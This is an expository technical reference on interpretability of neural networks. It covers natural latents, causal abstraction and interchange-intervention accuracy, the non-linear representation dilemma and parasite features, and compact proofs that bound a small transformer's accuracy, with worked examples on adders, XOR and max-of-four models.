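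$L_{\text{reading}}$ is harder to determine because nobody can calculate it without knowing the reader. A refinement improves the explanation if it saves at least as many bits on the model as it adds to $L_{\text{reading}}$. The paper guarantees an improvement when the coding scheme ranks descriptions in the same order as the reader's difficulty, but choosing such a scheme requires knowing what the reader finds difficult. The hope that shorter descriptions will be easier to read, unlike the theorems, depends on a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system.

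### Concepts that any reader would share

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which concepts would translate for every reader of a broad kind, so they don't need to describe a particular reader. Suppose Alice and Bob, who could be a person and a neural network, have each built a statistical model of the same environment. They agree on the probabilities of certain observations, but each explains those observations with an internal variable, or latent, that the other cannot see. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses.

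Wentworth and Lorell split the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and define two conditions on a latent:

- Mediation: for someone who knows the latent, $X_1$ carries no further information about $X_2$.
- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is $X_2$ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is natural. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions. The temperature satisfies redundancy because it can be measured from either region alone. It satisfies mediation because, once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give no information about those in the other.

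If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's determines Alice's. The exact version has a short proof. By redundancy, Alice can calculate her latent from $X_1$ or from $X_2$ and get the same value. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once we fix the value of Bob's latent, so her two calculations are independent as well. Two quantities that are independent and always equal cannot vary, so Bob's latent fixes the value of hers. (Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams, and *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an algebraic proof.)

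Among latents that satisfy mediation, only natural latents give this guarantee. Bob could use all of $X_1$ or all of $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. The guarantee holds for both choices only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

Real concepts usually satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the theorem has error terms, measured in bits. The mediation error $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$ that Bob's latent leaves unexplained. The redundancy error $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain for someone who has seen only one of the two parts. The uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is then at most

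$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Bob's latent is the bias, and Alice's is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. Unless the coin is close to fair, the second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. The average uncertainty is 0.058 bits, so the bound is about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Someone who knows the bias can therefore guess the majority with an error rate of at most 6%.

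Averages in bits can hide rare failures. If Bob's latent determines a yes-or-no latent of Alice's except for random mismatches in one case in a million, the remaining uncertainty is only about 0.00002 bits. A network's concept could match a person's almost perfectly on this measure and still differ in the few cases that an overseer most needs to know about.

Some observations have no natural latent. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be fair coin flips that agree 90% of the time. If the latent is $X_1$, mediation is perfect, but a person who sees only $X_2$ has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the latent. If the latent is a constant, redundancy is perfect, but the latent leaves the 0.53 bits of mutual information between the flips unexplained.

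The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which the predictions are nearly identical but the latents do not match. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls this the main remaining loophole, but replies that the agents could in principle settle their differences by experiment. If they disagree only about very rare events, the experiment might take a very long time. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, the subject of *Condensation*, also tries to derive shared abstract concepts from agreement on a few observable variables, according to *condensation and relevance*.

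Even an exact guarantee establishes only that a translation exists. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover them on an ordinary computer. Similarly, Bob's latent could determine Alice's without any known efficient way to compute hers from his.

### Who describes the reader?

All three approaches improve on "people can understand it", but none fully specifies both a reader and the effort of reading. Inference equivariance represents the reader as a function but doesn't account for how long that function takes to compute. Natural latents cover a whole class of readers and also leave out effort. Gauderis and colleagues do include a measure of effort, but they concede that standard measures of description length assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a person.

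Whether any networks fail inference equivariance depends on who chooses the reader and the translation. If an overseer fixes both in advance, most networks will fail. Description length needs a cutoff before any network can fail, and the paper doesn't set one. Naturalness is a demanding condition, but it applies to concepts rather than networks. A network might use a perfectly natural concept of temperature for something dangerous.

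The wiring and box costs are the easiest to check, since they are simple arithmetic once someone has chosen a coding scheme. Checking naturalness requires the joint probabilities of the observations, which are rarely available outside toy examples. Inference equivariance gives the strongest conclusion of the three about unseen behaviour, because a square that commutes on every input lets the reader predict every output. But a reader who has checked only a sample of inputs has the same $3/n$ bound as any other tester.

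The model of the user is the least developed part. The 2026 symmetries paper describes a person by a set of properties, such as reasoning only in linear terms, that are "assumed to be given". It does not explain how to discover these properties for a real doctor or safety auditor, whose abilities probably vary with the task and the time available. The reader could instead be an algorithm, given explanations that no person could follow. The two papers by Barbiero and colleagues and the one by Gauderis and colleagues report no studies of human readers. By contrast, Dragan and colleagues showed robot motions to people and discovered where their formula for legible motion failed.

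Researchers could test inference equivariance by showing people translated inputs, asking them to predict the network's outputs, and counting the mistakes. By the $3/n$ rule, a person would have to get about 3,000 predictions in a row right for researchers to conclude with 95% confidence that the person mispredicts fewer than one output in a thousand. At one minute per prediction, this would take 50 hours.

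## When is a simpler description of a network a true one?

A reader can predict every output of a network and still be wrong about how it works. Inference equivariance allows this because it compares only inputs and outputs. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard that much of the research on circuits now relies on. Under this standard, a simpler description of a network is true only if it also predicts the effects of changing the network's activations during a run.

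### Swapping one step of a sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. A researcher suspects that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. Ordinary tests can't confirm this, because the total is the same whatever the order of addition.

An interchange intervention can test the hypothesis that a network adds three numbers by first computing $S$, the sum of the first two, and storing it in a particular activation. The researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 6), where $S$ is 9. The researcher then reruns the base input, but replaces that activation with its value from the source run. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

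One successful swap is weak evidence, because the output can match the prediction by coincidence. Suppose a network has neurons $h_1 = a$ and $h_2 = b + c$ and outputs their sum, so it never computes $a + b$. If the researcher mistakes $h_2$ for $S$ and makes the same swap, the output is 1 + 11 = 12, as predicted. With (4, 5, 10) as the source, the predicted output is still 12, but the network gives 1 + 15 = 16.

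Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's}}{\text{all swaps tried}}$$

If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, mistaking $h_2$ for $S$ gives an IIA of 6.7%. A network that keeps $a + b$ in one neuron and $c$ in another scores 100%.

### Intervene, then abstract

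*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) builds the definition from causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that calculates its value from other variables. The network is the low-level model, and its variables are its inputs, neurons and outputs. The proposed algorithm is the high-level model, which for the adder has five variables: $a$, $b$, $c$, $S$ and the total. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value, and the variables that depend on it change accordingly.

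An alignment map $\tau$ says which activations stand for which variable of the algorithm, and so turns any state of the network into a state of the algorithm. A companion map $\omega$ does the same for interventions. The algorithm abstracts the network if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}) \quad \text{for every permitted intervention } i$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after intervention $i$ and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the matching intervention. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm. In the example, both routes must end at 12.

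Published definitions differ in which interventions they permit and how they restrict the maps. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many of them are special cases of one scheme. The usual choice for networks is constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons and no two groups overlap. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory, which also covers interventions that modify a mechanism instead of fixing a value. Their 2023 preprint of the same name breaks constructive abstraction into three operations: leaving variables out, merging variables, and merging values.

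An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard uses all three. One pair of neurons in their network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, like the second XOR network at the start of this reference. The abstraction merges the pair into one variable, "the two inputs are equal", which is true when both neurons have the same value. It also merges values, since differences of 0.2 and 0.7 both count as "not equal". Finally, it leaves out a later layer of four neurons.

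Large networks rarely store a variable in a neat group of neurons, so researchers usually change coordinates before testing an explanation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents a method for this called distributed alignment search. The researcher proposes an algorithm and decides how many coordinates each of its variables may occupy. Gradient descent then searches for a rotation of the activations under which interchange interventions, which swap values between inputs, produce the outputs the algorithm would give. The paper also describes a network that gives the right answer on every ordinary input but fails an interchange intervention, so the test can reject an explanation that behavioural tests would accept.

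### Any algorithm fits, given a powerful enough map

Nothing in the definition requires the change of coordinates to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens if it can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then abstracts any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
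- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers swaps built from real inputs, which are also the ones that researchers use in practice.

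The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. No two inputs share the same activations, so a layer's activations work like a serial number for the input. The map can be a giant lookup table that writes the value of each of the algorithm's variables into its own coordinate and copies the serial number into a spare one. A swap then creates a combination that no real input produces, such as the serial number of (1, 2, 3) with an $S$ of 9. The table needs an entry to turn this combination back into activations, and any entry works as long as the map stays invertible. The proof can therefore choose activations that make the rest of the network output 12, which the third assumption guarantees exist.

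The same construction works for a roundabout algorithm that first computes $a - b$ and then adds $2b + c$. In both cases the lookup table performs the algorithm's computation, much as the translation $\tau_X$ computed XOR for the reader who could not reason about it.

The second assumption matters most. If a network keeps only $a$ and $b + c$, its activations don't determine $b$, so no map can recover $a + b$ from them. Real networks seem to lose little information this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights almost surely satisfies the assumption, if we ignore rounding.

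The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. If that map amounts to a lookup table, it might be impossible to learn from data. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained small invertible networks as alignment maps. Their first task takes four short lists of numbers and asks whether the statement "the first two lists match" has the same truth value as "the last two match". With linear maps, the IIA for the obvious algorithm fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network, which would suggest that the layer no longer held the intermediate results in a usable form, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80% on this yes-or-no task.

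They also tested the Pythia language models on a simple grammar task. A sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and later says that Kristi gave something to someone, whom the model has to name as "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names recur. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless matched the algorithm to models of every size, and reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights.

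These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. A random model has not learned an algorithm, so a perfect score on it must come from the map. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Networks may store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. But once researchers allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how complex a map can be before it starts performing the task itself.

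More encouragingly, the complexity of the map needed for a good match carries some information about the network, though nobody has turned it into an accepted measure. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly before, during and after that point, but simpler maps did well only on a trained model, and the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task.

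### Many explanations of one small network

Competing explanations can arise even without powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many of them using simple maps that only assign ranges of activations to 0 or 1. They chose networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations instead of searching for a good one.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. They explained it in two ways. In one, they listed every circuit (here, any subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output), kept those that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and then listed every consistent way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates. In the other, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its intermediate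 steps with an IIA of 100%.

They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. When they started from algorithms instead, they tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas that a network of this depth could implement, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but this effect levelled off at four gates.

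These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection that hardly matters, and the same algorithm counts twice if it matches two sets of neurons. But the search skipped the densest circuits and any gate spread over several neurons, so it missed some explanations. The more serious finding is that two different formulas passed the strictest test available, so a perfect IIA does not show that a network uses one algorithm rather than another.

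Nobody can list every circuit in a large model. Méloux and colleagues did train a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This makes it less likely that the problem is peculiar to logic gates, though those layers were only three neurons wide. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the alignment map between a given network and a given algorithm is generally not unique. (Steering vectors have a similar problem, since different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour.)

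### Would linear maps be enough?

The obvious response to the vacuity theorem is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the lookup table, and it makes sense if networks store most features as directions. However, Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some features differently, with days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix.

Even linear maps can credit a network with a step that it doesn't seem to take. Compare two adders:

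| | Neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step adder | $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = c$ | $h_1 + h_2$ |
| One-step adder | $g_1 = a + b + c$ and $g_2 = a + b - c$ | $g_1$ |

The one-step adder computes the total immediately and ignores $g_2$. But half of $g_1 + g_2$ is $a + b$, and half of $g_1 - g_2$ is $c$, so we can use $a + b$ and $c$ as new coordinates. Their values are 3 and 3 on the base input (1, 2, 3), and 9 and 6 on the source input (4, 5, 6). If we replace the base's $a + b$ with 9 and convert back, $g_1$ becomes 9 + 3 = 12, as the two-step hypothesis predicts. Every other swap works too, so the hypothesis scores 100% on both adders.

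Researchers disagree about whether such a result is an error. Makelov and colleagues called similar cases interpretability illusions, because the swap relies on a part of the network that has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that this is not necessarily a fault. The adders partly support that reply. The two-step adder's output depends only on $h_1 + h_2$, so it also ignores one direction, $h_1 - h_2$, and the two networks differ only in their coordinates. "First computes $a + b$" may therefore not describe a real difference between them.

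An explanation that joins two unrelated things is harder to defend. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Someone then adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no effect on anything. The model doesn't use gender to choose between "is" and "are", but a linear map can make it look as though it does.

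Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gender neuron $d$ is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The activation $s$ controls the verb, which is plural when $s$ is positive. Both words are singular, so $s = -1$ for both. Now suppose we use the coordinates $u = d$ and $v = s - d$. For "man", $u = -1$ and $v = 0$. If we swap in $u = 1$ from "woman" and leave $v$ alone, converting back gives $s = v + u = 1$, and the verb becomes plural. The gender neuron still affects nothing in the model itself, so the change in $s$ comes entirely from the choice of coordinates.

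Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It needs a direction that separates inputs into two classes and another direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can join the two if

$$w\,(m + t) < 2rk$$

Here $r$ is how far each class lies from zero along the separating direction, and $w$ is the greatest spread within a class. Along the steering direction, $t$ is the threshold beyond which the output is settled, $k$ is the smallest distance between any input's reading and $t$, and $m$ is the largest reading. If the classes lie at least 1 from zero, the threshold is 1, and every steering reading is 2 or −2, the condition becomes $3w < 2$, that is, $w < 2/3$. Tight, well-separated classes are common in trained networks, so parasite features may be too.

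They looked for parasite features in two real models, using rotations followed by a further linear change to just two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, they found a map that made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, they studied two-digit addition, where the supposed feature is whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A published benchmark had proposed this feature as a plausible part of how the model adds, but rotations alone had failed to find it. The slightly more flexible maps found it, with strong effects on held-out examples.

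The model doesn't seem to use the carry feature to add. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the feature's two directions, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In a case of subject-verb agreement where the feature was genuine, the two could line up. The removal test isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. But the same maps could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no method of addition would need.

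It might help to allow only linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does, because this would limit the amplification that the proof for parasite features relies on. It wouldn't remove the problem, though, since Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar result under stricter conditions for rotations, which preserve length.

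### New inputs and unused parts

A lookup table should fail on inputs it doesn't contain, so researchers could require a map to work on new ones. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this approach. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low IIA on sentences with different names.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as new. The high scores on random networks came from held-out data that differed from the training data only by chance, and the parasite features also passed a test of that kind. Changing the names is a harder test because it alters something the algorithm is supposed to ignore. For any other task, a researcher would have to work out which changes do the same. *small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic* gives an abstraction that is exact as long as two inputs always have the same value, but makes a wrong prediction once they can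 differ. Testing it only on cases where the inputs were equal would not have exposed the error. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the most useful way to approach the question of which maps to permit.

Another option is to require an explanation to account for every component, by showing that the components it uses matter and the ones it omits don't. Méloux and colleagues point out that this requirement is part of the full theory of causal abstraction, whereas a typical IIA test covers only the components the researcher chose. The removal test on Llama checked whether the components used matter, and it cast doubt on the carry feature. But a true explanation can fail the requirement if the model has a backup for the mechanism. A lookup table might still pass, because it could be built so that changing the leftover coordinates doesn't affect the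 output.

### Living with several explanations

If no test singles out one explanation of a network, perhaps we don't need one that does. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations of a network could be acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. They doubt that we could use simplicity to choose between them, because rejecting a completely different account for needing one more neuron seems arbitrary.

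Judging a description by whether it predicts the results of edits works well when an engineer wants to do something specific. If two accounts of the XOR network both predict the result of an edit, the engineer can use either. The test works less well for an overseer who wants to know that something is absent. Even if a benign algorithm has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, a less benign one could score just as well on the same inputs and behave differently on others. The overseer would have to find where the remaining explanations disagree and test the network there, which is practical with two explanations but not with 910,000.

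### Which changes of description are harmless?

Some explanations differ only in notation, like the same temperature given in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Two papers from 2026 try to identify conditions under which the only remaining disagreements between explanations are of this kind.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider networks that store each concept in a block of several coordinates. Different training runs may store the same concept with different numbers inside the block. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction based on those blocks exactly when it makes an invertible change within each block and then reorders the coordinates. The researcher must also track which coordinates belong to which concept.

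Mixing blocks can make fixing one concept depend on the value of another. For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two yes-or-no concepts, and replace them with $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, where $\oplus$ means XOR. This loses no information, but setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying the value of $y_2$ into $y_1$. Some abstractions survive a change that mixes blocks, but by the theorem, at least one does not.

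The change inside a block can be arbitrarily non-linear, so non-linearity is not harmful in itself. In a small experiment on artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues also translated edits from one trained network to another block by block, and the edits had roughly the intended effects. But their theorem assumes that the blocks are known and that the original abstraction holds. If a researcher starts with a parasite feature, the permitted changes will preserve it too.

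In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model from the low-level one, so that nobody has to guess an algorithm first. They assume that many low-level variables share the same causes and effects. For example, if three neurons all influence the same four others, a diagram needs 12 arrows to show this directly, but only seven if the arrows pass through a single hidden factor. Saulus and colleagues prove that such factors form a causal abstraction of the original system.

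To make the factors identifiable, they add an "anchor assumption". Roughly, each factor must have some low-level variables that influence only that factor, and some that only that factor influences. Every solution is then a simple relabelling or rescaling of the true one. They tested the theory on simulated systems with known answers, and examined the abstractions their method learned from a network that does arithmetic. Whether large language models have anchors is an open question. Superposition gives some reason for doubt, since a neuron that takes part in many features is unlikely to serve only one factor.

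### The four tests

Causal abstraction doesn't require that a person be able to understand the simpler description. Every network is a perfect abstraction of itself under the identity map, so the definition helps a person only if we also limit the size of the algorithm. Whether a network can fail to match a given algorithm depends on which maps are permitted. Almost every network matches if the maps are unrestricted, but many fail if only rotations are allowed, including Llama on the carry feature.

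It does better on checking, because anyone with access to the activations can run swaps and count the results. It also gives more information about unseen behaviour than a test of outputs, because it predicts the effects of edits that nobody has made yet. But this holds only if the equation is true for every permitted intervention, and an IIA is measured on only a sample of them. For the three-digit adder, a computer can try all million pairs of base and source inputs. For a language model, a run of successful swaps is subject to the same $3/n$ bound as any other set of tests without failures. A proof could cover every swap, provided someone can find one short enough to check.

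## Does understanding a network make proofs about it shorter?

The obvious way to prove something about a network's behaviour is to run it on every possible input, but this usually takes far too long. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using explanations of how a network works to shorten such proofs. Researchers who understand the network should be able to guarantee its performance without checking every input. The length of the proof and the tightness of the guarantee then measure how good the explanation is.

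### From explanation to verifier

The proposal turns an explanation into a verifier, a program that reads a network's weights and outputs a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, write the requirement as an inequality. In simplified notation:

$$V(\theta, \pi) \le \mathrm{accuracy}(\theta) \quad \text{for every network } \theta \text{ and every explanation } \pi$$

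The inequality has to hold even when the explanation is false. Otherwise someone could submit "the network is always right" as an explanation, and the verifier would return that claim as its guarantee. With a sound verifier, a bad explanation leads to a low guarantee but never a false one.

A complete proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument, written once, that the verifier never overstates the accuracy of any network of a given design. The second is a record of the verifier's run on one set of weights, which gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The record is usually much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

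Two verifiers need no explanation of the network. The brute-force verifier runs the network on every input and counts the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most compute. The other outputs 0% as a lower bound on accuracy without looking at the weights. This bound is valid and takes no compute, but it is vacuous, meaning it would be true of any network. An explanation is useful if it leads to a verifier that takes much less compute than brute force and still guarantees something substantial.

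### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head, no ReLU neurons and about 8,300 weights. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, and on average the models get 99.92% of them right. Checking every input takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion.

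Each model's head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, so for the input (10, 25, 59, 60) about 77% of the attention goes to 60 and nearly all the rest to 59. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. The last number also reaches the output through a path that bypasses the head, but this path and the order of the numbers have little effect.

The simplest way to save work is to avoid checking every combination of four numbers. In the input (10, 25, 60, 40), each number contributes separately to the lead of the right answer, 60, over any wrong one. The 10 and the 25 together therefore can't reduce that lead more than the worse of them would if it appeared twice. If the model is right on (10, 10, 60, 40) and (25, 25, 60, 40) in every order of the first three numbers, it must also be right on (10, 25, 60, 40). The verifier needs to check only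 inputs with at most three distinct numbers, and it can assume the worst order instead of trying them all. That leaves about 179,000 cases. By also reusing shared intermediate results, Gross and colleagues reduced the computation to about 34 million operations. The guaranteed accuracy is 95.3% on average.

This "cubic" proof still requires checking combinations of three numbers. To avoid that, the verifier has to use more of what the model learned. For example, attention hardly depends on the last number, and small numbers receive very little attention, so the verifier can group all sufficiently small numbers and assume the worst case among them. Such shortcuts reduce the computation to about 2 million operations, but the guarantee drops to 70.2%.

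Without one further trick, it would have dropped to 34.9%. Suppose a verifier has to find the lowest sum of two quantities that both depend on the largest number in the input. If that number is 20, the quantities are 5 and −4, and if it is 50, they are −4 and 5. The sum is always 1, but a verifier that minimises each quantity separately gets −8, because it combines values that never occur together. The trick is to move the part of one quantity that varies with the largest number into the other before minimising, which here gives 1.

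| Proof | Operations | Average guarantee | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without the trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column counts unexplained dimensions, which are the free parameters someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer unexplained dimensions. They take this as suggestive evidence that shorter proofs need more understanding.

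The table also suggests that understanding what the models learned shortens the proofs much less than knowing their architecture does. The cubic proof, which relies mainly on facts that would hold for any transformer of this design, accounts for a 4-million-fold saving. Proofs that also use the details of what the models learned save only another factor of 16 and lose 25 percentage points. That factor would matter more with a realistic vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, a proof that goes through triples has $10^{15}$ cases, while one that goes through pairs has $10^{10}$.

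Comparing models under the same proof strategy gives better evidence. Some strategies replace the table of attention scores with a simple approximation based on the size of each number. Models whose real scores matched the approximation more closely tended to get higher guarantees, without needing longer proofs. The cubic strategy also worked on longer lists. For finding the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed an average of 88.4% in under two minutes.

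### Errors with no known structure

No explanation matches a trained network exactly, and a proof has to allow for the worst case of the difference. In the earlier example, 100 unexplained neurons could each add 0.05, so the proof had to allow for a total of 5. If each neuron adds or subtracts 0.05 at random, the total is typically about 0.5, but a proof can't assume that the signs are random.

The gap between typical and worst-case errors widens when error matrices are multiplied. If four 100-by-100 error matrices have entries of 0.1 or −0.1 with random signs, each entry in the product of two of them is a sum of 100 terms of size 0.01. That sum is typically about 0.1 but could be as large as 1. Multiplying by the third and fourth matrices leaves the typical entry at about 0.1 but raises the worst case to 10 and then 100. Someone could rule out the worst case by multiplying the matrices and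 checking the result, but the proof was supposed to avoid that work.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to simplify separately each of the matrices that determine attention. Their simplification of the combined matrix had only a small error, but the error they could prove from the separate pieces was orders of magnitude larger, and the guarantee became trivial. They call these compounding structureless errors, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't build up in practice. (They suggest estimating typical errors instead of bounding the worst ones, which is the approach ARC has taken.)

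### Adding on a circle

The max-of-four models have no ReLU neurons, which make up much of an ordinary transformer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a network with 512 of them that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had shown that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, but not how the neurons combine the angles. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

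$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a candidate answer and $k$ is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own angle $\phi$ and contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve.

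This explanation makes it possible to bound the error with little computation. In the part of the calculation that matters, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, so a rectangle's height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from its neuron's angle. Adding up these errors takes one pass over the neurons and covers all 3,481 input pairs. For the main network's four frequencies, the proven limit on the error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Rectangles that are too high partly cancel those that are too low, but Yip and colleagues had no quick way to calculate how much. Bounding the error in the integral is also a weaker result than guaranteeing a share of right answers.

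### Two rival explanations

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine pairs of rearrangements of five objects, with 120 possible rearrangements and therefore 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had each proposed a mechanism to explain networks of this kind. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the two mechanisms as inconsistent with each other and note that the field has no systematic way to choose between them.

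Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, which combines observations from the first two. Their verifier constructs an idealised network that follows this explanation exactly. Because of a symmetry, a single run of this network shows how far the right answer's score exceeds the others on every pair. The verifier then calculates how much the real network's outputs could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right.

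The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. Some, for example, lacked some of the neurons it requires. For the 55 networks with no known departures from the explanation, the guarantee averaged 91.7%. Without the failed proofs, the explanation's proposers might have applied it to every network.

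Wu and colleagues also built a verifier from one of the earlier explanations, that each neuron treats certain groups of rearrangements alike. It could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. Interventions had seemed to support this explanation, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network the explanation could not describe, the results still seemed to support it. A tight guarantee is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than those interventions were.

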